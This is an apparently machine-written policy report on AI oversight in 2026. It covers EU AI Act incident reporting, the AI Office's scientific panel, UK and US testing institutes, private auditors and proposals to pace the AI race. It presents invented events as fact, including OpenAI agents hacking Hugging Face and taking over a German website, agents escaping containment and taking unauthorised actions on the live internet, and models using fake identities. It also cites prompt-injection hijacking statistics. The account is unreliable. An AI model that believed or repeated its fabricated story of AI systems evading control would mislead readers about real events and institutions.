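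For now, the working channel is the one to the AI Office. Since 2 August the Office has had formal powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models and enforce their duties, although it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

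The amendment also gives the Office some of the national authorities' future work. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will report incidents with that system to the AI Office. Critical infrastructure is an exception, so a report about AI that controls a water supply would still go to a national authority. The Office must promptly pass what it receives to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company with its European office in Dublin caused an accident in Lisbon, this provision would only require the Office to tell the Irish authority, not the Portuguese one.

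The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft, on 26 September. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. Meanwhile, Spain's AI authority has written its own guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes. The postponement makes the delay less urgent, but if each country decides for itself what counts as serious, the Commission will find it hard to compare their reports.

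### One system and one event

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the draft guidance, arguing that it assumes each incident is a single event caused by a single AI system. The paper gives the example of the German fuel market, where sellers' pricing algorithms began reacting to each other and prices rose without any explicit coordination. No single program had to fail, so no provider had an obvious malfunction to report. The paper also cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

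New guidance could close only part of this gap. The Act defines a serious incident as something that goes wrong with "an AI system", and higher fuel prices are not clearly among the harms it lists. Making the fuel case reportable would probably require changing the Act. But the definition already covers some chains of events because it includes indirect harm. Mondaq (2025) gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient through a doctor's later decision. The same reasoning could apply if the analysis passed through a second AI system instead of a doctor.

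Fernández Ashman and her co-authors also doubt that the 2025 espionage campaign would be clearly reportable under the draft, because its effect built up over many tasks rather than coming from a single event. But Claude is a general-purpose model, so Article 55 is the more relevant provision. Responsibility can be clear even when many agents are involved, as in the attack on Hugging Face, where all the agents were OpenAI's. It would be harder to know who should report if agents from two developers caused harm together and each company could see only its own part of the incident.

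The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly, and the final guidance would be the natural place to do so. It has partly addressed one complaint, that the draft gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to report an incident. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that people can now submit suspected breaches through a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, both confidential. But these tools are for breaches of the Act, so a researcher who finds something alarming but apparently legal may still have nowhere to report it.

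### What the AI Office heard about the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about separate cases of unauthorised hacking by their AI systems, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act, although California officials said it was not reportable under their own law. The article warns, however, that future incidents may not be reportable under the Act.

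One reason for doubt is that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, as TNW points out. At least one of the models in the July intrusion was on the market, but if every agent in the next incident runs on an unreleased model, the developer will have a better argument for staying silent. However, the EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* recounts an argument that the Act covers dangerous hacking abilities throughout a model's life, even before release, if the developer plans to offer the model in the EU.

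The German website that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring is a better test of timing. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts there over two months. In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Reuters had found that OpenAI officials knew about the incident for weeks before the story came out on 4 September. If "weeks" means at least two, they knew by 21 August, and a five-day deadline would have expired by 26 August. That deadline may not have applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable damage. The Commission could at least publish the filing date, which would let outsiders judge the delay without revealing anything sensitive.

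Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon in November that the Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

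The Commission had already sent information requests in August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

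No public evidence shows that the Office learned of any of these incidents before the harm occurred, or even before the public did. The reports have been useful for investigating the incidents afterwards.

### The scientific panel

The panel could in principle raise the alarm earlier, because its members need only suspect a danger. Under *Article 90*, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should carry the extra duties. The alert must include a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel does not have to wait for harm to occur, so it could issue an alert about the message board or a newly discovered ability to design weapons.

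The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium. Every EU country has at least one member and none has more than three. Ten members, including two Americans, two Canadians and one Chinese researcher, come from outside the EU and its close partners. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, is one of the Canadians.

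*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve in a personal capacity. During their term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that might look like a conflict, including relevant circumstances of close family, and keep the declaration up to date. The Office can dismiss members who break these rules.

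The rules do not remove every tie to the industry, and a panel without any such ties might know too little. One member is Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for developers. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wanted members with this kind of experience, and argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the panel needed independent evaluators who had uncovered dangers in models. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR, which relies on developers' goodwill, to help it spot models evading human control. Public declarations let others see such ties, but not whether a tie has influenced a vote.

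An alert needs the votes of a majority of all members, or 31 of 60. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to act. If it decides to use them, it must first inform the AI Board, where the member states sit. Otherwise it closes the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and an alert is not complete while the Office is waiting for more information it has requested. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

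Getting evidence is harder, because the panel has no right to demand records from a company. A rapporteur, a member the Commission has appointed as lead author, can ask the Office to obtain them if a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The Office again has two weeks to decide. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see what the company sends, so at least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert based on those records would come from members who had not read them. Members may start work on an alert at any time, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the Office has requested.

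The two two-week periods add up to four weeks, not counting the time the company needs to answer or the panel needs to vote. That is too slow for an intrusion that lasted three days. It might have been fast enough for a problem that built up gradually, such as the agents' use of the message board from May, if someone at OpenAI had told the panel.

The Commission has not announced any qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and has since contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions asked for every case in which a model had broken out of containment. An alert would have added little, since the Office was already investigating. Alerts will matter more when the panel suspects a model that the Office has overlooked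 or would prefer to leave alone for political reasons. In the second case, an alert would at least force a decision, but the public might never hear of it.

### Authority over member states and foreign developers

A single European country would struggle to do this work. Few could recruit dozens of specialists, and a developer might withdraw its model from a small market rather than answer a difficult question. The EU can threaten to fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, whereas the maximum under California's law is $1 million per violation. The EU can also share news among governments. The Commission planned a technical briefing on recent AI incidents for the AI Board's meeting of 17 September, according to Reporter.gr's *Ανοίγει την Πέμπτη (17/9) η συζήτηση για θέσπιση παγκόσμιων κανόνων*. Such briefings can let a country with no frontier developer hear what the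 Office has learned without approaching OpenAI directly.

In spring 2026, the Commission had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* recounts that OpenAI offered access to a new cybersecurity model, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Since August, the Commission's AI Office has had the legal power to insist on access. It is less certain that the Office has enough people to use that access, since only 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

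Member states have kept some control. Zenner says that they had to approve the panel's rules and used that power to press for national quotas, and doubts that every small country has an expert on the most advanced models. Member states also kept national oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, policing and border control, where a government might not want EU officials to read its incident reports. When a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into it, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, so a warning about an attack in progress would have to go through a faster, informal channel.

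The strongest opposition to the EU's authority comes from the United States. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that formal proceedings could worsen relations. The developers may also have a legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research.

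The EU has a good claim to act when an incident, such as the takeover of the German website, harms people or organisations in Europe. Its impartiality is easier to question, because the AI Office investigates American developers while also promoting European AI companies, and Virkkunen's responsibilities include making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. It was therefore sensible to send the August requests to European and Asian companies as well. A scientific panel with members from outside Europe could also help persuade sceptics, especially if the Office published its reasons each time it acted on or closed an alert.

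Under the amended Act, officials supervising AI systems can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff, but only within the Union. OpenAI and Anthropic keep test records and staff in the United States, where the Office can only send questions and rely on the threat of a fine to get complete answers.

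## Government testing institutes and private auditors as checks on developers

The EU's AI Office can threaten to fine a developer for a false answer, but someone outside the company has to examine the model to know the answer is false. The best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies submit models to both voluntarily, and neither can demand a model or stop its release.

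### What the two institutes do

AISI dates from November 2023 and is part of Britain's science department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. CAISI is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. Mehta notes that since 2025 it has focused on cyber, biological and chemical risks that tests can demonstrate.

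AISI is much better funded than CAISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put AISI's government backing at £360 million (about $480 million) and CAISI's budget for this year at about $10 million. In October, Britain promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

When AISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and ministers, and it can publish. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, so governments and banks without access could read the warning. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic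 skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

AISI was also fairly quick to report trouble in its own tests. On 28 July its staff noticed that AI agents in a hacking exercise had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. It published a first report seven days later, on 4 August, and a second on 23 October, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). OpenAI took 56 days from its first warning sign to its public statement about Hugging Face, though AISI had less to lose commercially. The AISI episode also shows that outside testing can cause incidents.

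AISI is less open about what it tests. When asked in January which companies had submitted their latest models, the government replied that it does not give a running commentary (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), so the public can't easily tell when a developer has withheld a model. In September the chair of the Commons business committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

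### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary way for the US government to examine models early:

1. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design classified tests of hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
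2. A developer can ask whether its model has reached that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

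The executive order expressly rules out any licence or compulsory approval. A May draft would have given the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never reach it.

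Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of the NSA over a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone, but its tests are secret. A developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. Foreign developers may also be reluctant to hand a model to a US intelligence agency.

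The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse could use test results to warn the people who need to know. But Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the order does not settle whether officials could publish what companies submit or use it against them.

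The government had other powers to block a model, and ten days later, on 12 June, it used one: an export control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Press accounts trace the directive to Amazon's complaints. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes wording that extended it even to "foreign national Anthropic employees". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

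Export controls are a poor way to handle a safety warning because they sort users by nationality. Under the directive, an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but a British security team defending a hospital could not. The controls also left allied testers uninformed. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates from national AI safety institutes, meeting in Seoul in July, asked to see relevant US government information before Washington took similar steps.

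### The model that Britain did not get

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations did get access. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The model was designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences and had looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models, so it was very much the kind of model AISI exists to examine.

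Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. In its launch announcement, it said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners, some of them abroad. AISI got no explanation either, according to a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model but cited its "trusted relationships" and its early access to some of the most capable models.

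A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this the next day. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This makes some sense, since a dangerous model could leak from any extra tester. But the official's account does not fit what happened in early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, and AISI had tested Astra beforehand. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or OpenAI did not follow it, or Anthropic had reasons of its own.

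The Next Web had suggested that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that AISI would not get these models either.

The White House then reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days until AISI's access was restored, on about 11 October. That was 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal and partly credited a summit with King Charles. He conceded to Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology can't be sure such an arrangement will last (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

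The voluntary system failed for over a month, just as developers were releasing several powerful models. No one broke a promise or a law, and AISI's money and expertise gave it no way to object.

### Would legal powers have helped?

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Two parliamentary committees have reached similar conclusions. According to Mondaq, the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September that an Act of Parliament define AISI's role. OpenAI has also suggested giving AISI a central place in any new British regime.

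In November, the Commons business committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal power to access models and no duty to report incidents or near misses, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block a release. Ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the evidence. On 10 November, Australia announced a similar division of roles, in which a new regulator would enforce compulsory independent evaluation and the country's own institute would be technical adviser (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)).

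Keeping the tester separate from the regulator makes sense because developers talk more freely to scientists who can't fine them, and scientists can more easily admit that a test was wrong if they don't have to defend a ban.

But a British statute might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and Anthropic wasn't offering this one there. If the White House had turned its request into an export control, Anthropic would also have had to break either British or American law. A statute would help more with models that companies want to sell in Britain, since a developer would have to allow testing or give up those sales. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.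 The October reversal is evidence against this view only for as long as it lasts.

### Whose interests do the testers serve?

CAISI is an American agency that tests AI models from American companies and their Chinese rivals. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 sets of tests. One experiment measured hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims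 four times as often as the American models did.

The security results are useful to anyone considering these models, and other researchers can run similar tests because DeepSeek's models can be downloaded. The choice of questions is easier to criticise, because CAISI looked for Chinese government claims but ran no matching test for claims that favour the US government. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. Accurate results can still serve a trade policy, so a reader in Brazil or Indonesia would reasonably want a second opinion.

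Britain's AI Security Institute provides a partial check on CAISI's finding that Chinese models were behind. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute therefore agrees with CAISI that the Chinese models were behind, but it measured something different, and its result is less favorable to the United States.

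A finding that embarrassed an American company or the president would be a harder test of CAISI's impartiality. In mid-September Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, and officials who work for him might hesitate to publish a report contradicting him. But in October he set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that within days the task force announced that developers must report security incidents with their models. The administration evidently takes some of the dangers seriously, but it treats them mainly as matters of national security, so its findings are more likely to stay secret. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* observes that foreign governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments.

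Britain has interests too, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promotes it as an "honest broker". Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British firms win a share of the market for AI assurance, the business of testing and certifying AI systems. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to Britain by 2030. An institute that helps firms sell tests may find it awkward to announce that those tests are inadequate. AISI's dependence on goodwill is probably a stronger pressure, but the institute still published unflattering results about Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in August.

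### California's private route

California's new laws of September 2026 provide for a registry of AI auditors and for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems against safety standards. SB 53 had not given the state a systematic way to check whether developers were keeping their promises. In November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors still concluded in their Carnegie study that California needed a stronger supply of evaluators.

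The idea resembles "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark that Mehta describes. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, then license and audit private regulators who compete to oversee developers. Competition should reward whoever finds better and cheaper tests.

Letting developers choose and pay their own auditors could reward leniency, because a strict auditor risks losing the next contract to an easier one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Customers can use a registry to find qualified auditors, and the state can strike auditors off it, but a registry does not by itself change who pays. Working without a fee does not remove the pressure either. METR took no payment for its inquiry at OpenAI, but it agreed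 to limits on what it would examine and worried about being invited back.

Independence is also of little use without access. Mehta proposes a measure of outside testing that takes account of both:

Weighted hours = hours of testing × independence × access

The maximum independence score is 1. Access counts as 1.0 for a tester with the full model, 0.7 for one who can retrain it, 0.4 for one with a generous connection to it, and 0.2 for one who can only send it questions. These access values are Mehta's placeholders, and the hours and independence scores below are invented.

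| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor paid by the developer, with the full model | 500 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Government institute that can only send questions | 500 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90 |
| Government institute that can retrain the model | 500 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 315 |

On these figures, the paid auditor's work counts for more than twice as much as the institute's until the institute gets better access. AISI's total for Mythos 5.1 before its release would have been zero. But the formula probably overrates the paid auditor, because it would give 40 per cent credit to one who found a serious danger and agreed to leave it out of the report.

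The best argument for public testers is that they have no clients to lose. They can also work with classified weapons knowledge that no company should hold, and an elected legislature can call them to account, although AISI was slow to appear before one. Private auditors are harder for a government to silence. The White House could cut AISI off with a request, and a future president could close CAISI or redirect it again, but a dozen private firms could keep testing and check each other's results. Private auditors can also pay salaries closer to those at the developers than AISI can.

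Lawmakers can get most of the advantages of both public institutes and private auditors by not letting developers choose their auditors. A regulator could charge developers a levy, assign auditors from a registry for fixed terms, and require them to report any serious finding to the regulator the same day they report it to the company. A public institute would repeat a sample of the tests, because a state that can't run a test itself can't tell whether a private one is any good. Britain already has some parts of this system. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI write the requirements for auditors and the national accreditation service certify the firms.

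Such a scheme would still apply only within one country. A British regulator could not assign an auditor to a model that a company offers only to Americans, so it would have to rely on an American check that it trusted. Mehta proposes that national bodies use a common format for reports and recognise each other's work, as banking supervisors do. British officials would need to see more than a classified score to accept an NSA finding under that arrangement.

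## The 2026 proposals to slow the race: who may act on signs of unsafe competition

A tester can find a dangerous ability by examining one model, but unsafe competition concerns how several companies react to each other. The evidence of those reactions is usually in internal messages that testers don't read.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI followed with proposals in the autumn.

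### Signs of a race

Shortened testing is the clearest sign of unsafe competition if a rival's launch date is the reason for it. But a team may also finish early because its tools have improved. To tell the difference, an assessor would need the original testing plan, the reason for the change and a list of what the testers left out.

Another sign is that a developer weakens a safeguard because a rival did. Suppose a model stops refusing certain questions about viruses three weeks after a more permissive competitor starts taking the developer's customers. Outsiders can detect the change by asking the old and new versions the same questions, but they can't tell why the developer made it. The developer may have found that the old filter was blocking nurses and students.

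Faster AI-driven research is harder to interpret, because speed alone does not show that anyone is skipping safety work. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025, Scientific American reports. The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company has not reached that point but could do so sooner than most institutions expect. OpenAI attributes its steep acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The worrying case is a company that knows its safety work is falling behind and carries on because its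 rivals are doing the same.

### Why a warning alone does not stop a race

A simple game with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Developers A and B each choose between testing fully and racing (cutting tests to launch sooner). If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 5 points each. If only one races, it earns 9 and the other earns 2. Racing also makes a serious accident more likely, which lowers both developers' expected scores by 2 points for each one that races. A lone racer therefore gets 9 − 2 = 7 and its careful rival gets 2 − 2 = 0, while two racers get 5 − 4 = 1 each.

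A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 7 points instead of 5 if B slows down and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real companies, none of which could slow down alone without falling behind.

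If an engineer warns A that B has cut its tests, A would get 0 points for testing fully and 1 for racing, so it races. If the engineer reports that B is testing fully, A would get 5 for testing fully and 7 for racing, so it still races. A warning could change A's choice by persuading it that accidents would hurt it more than it had thought. But full testing would always be the better choice only if the expected loss from each racer rose from 2 points to more than 4, and much of the damage from a real accident would fall on people outside both companies.

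If an authority takes 3 points from any developer that cuts its tests, testing fully becomes the best choice whatever the other developer does. A lone racer gets 4 points, less than the 5 it would get by testing, and a developer that races against another racer gets −2, less than the 0 it would get by testing. But if the authority catches only half of offenders, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 points and a lone racer gets 5.5, more than it would get by testing. For testing to be the best choice in both cases, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 2.

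A third developer, C, then starts racing in a country where the limit does not apply. A and B each lose another 2 points from the accidents expected from C's racing, and any developer that tests fully loses 3 more points because customers move to C.

| A's points | Both A and B test fully | Only A races | Only B races | Both A and B race | A's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, with or without a warning | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Race |
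| Limit with a certain penalty of 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −2 | Test fully |
| Same limit, with C racing outside it | 0 | 2 | −5 | −4 | Race |

A penalty above 5 would still hold A and B to the limit. But they would then earn nothing while C kept racing, and would have good reason to lobby to repeal the limit.

Real developers compete repeatedly, and caution may bring them commercial benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which responsible companies attract better recruits and rivals copy them to compete. In the game, the limit would be unnecessary if testing fully brought a benefit of more than 2 points. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the race to the top has a strong effect but still wants a slowdown.

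Companies have sometimes slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. But both kept releasing advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

### Amodei's pacing plan

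In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The plan would give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training.

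Anthropic immediately committed to the plan's first step, letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

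In the game, embedded evaluators make detection more likely. They could learn why managers had shortened a test. METR's researchers could hardly have done that in six days at OpenAI, working from an agreed list of questions. But METR could only publish, without the regulatory powers that back a bank supervisor. As Infobae observes, this step lets others watch Anthropic without slowing it down.

The slowdown itself depends on developers in democratic countries agreeing on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of such a limit. A model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer could develop it further. Amodei thinks the US government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some of the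 talks between developers.

Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. 24 часа's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* lists Amodei's options from easiest to hardest, starting with shared tests before release and a ban on plainly dangerous uses. The next option is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The hardest is a general slowdown or pause, which Amodei doubts is possible soon because countries could not easily verify it.

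Amodei has a large stake in the outcome. Infobae, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in a stock market listing. Amodei promises in his essay that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage. This promise makes the plan easier for the leading companies to accept, but it also gives everyone trailing them a reason to distrust the plan.

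### The antitrust dispute

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, responded within days. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In his view, such companies want barriers to entry that would protect their established position. Ferguson said this was a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

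A joint slowdown could violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but condemn some kinds of agreement without weighing them. Agreements between competitors simply to restrict output are one such kind, and a court could see a joint slowdown that way, however good the safety reasons. The firm thinks companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. But that would leave out the part of Amodei's plan meant to stop the race.

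Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not call the safety concerns fake. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and it cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

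Others think no waiver is necessary. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver. Antitrust experts told Reuters that existing doctrines already allow competitors to coordinate against catastrophic risks. That may be true of exchanging warnings, which the Frontier Model Forum designed its agreement to allow, but it is much less certain that companies could legally agree on how fast each may improve its products without a waiver.

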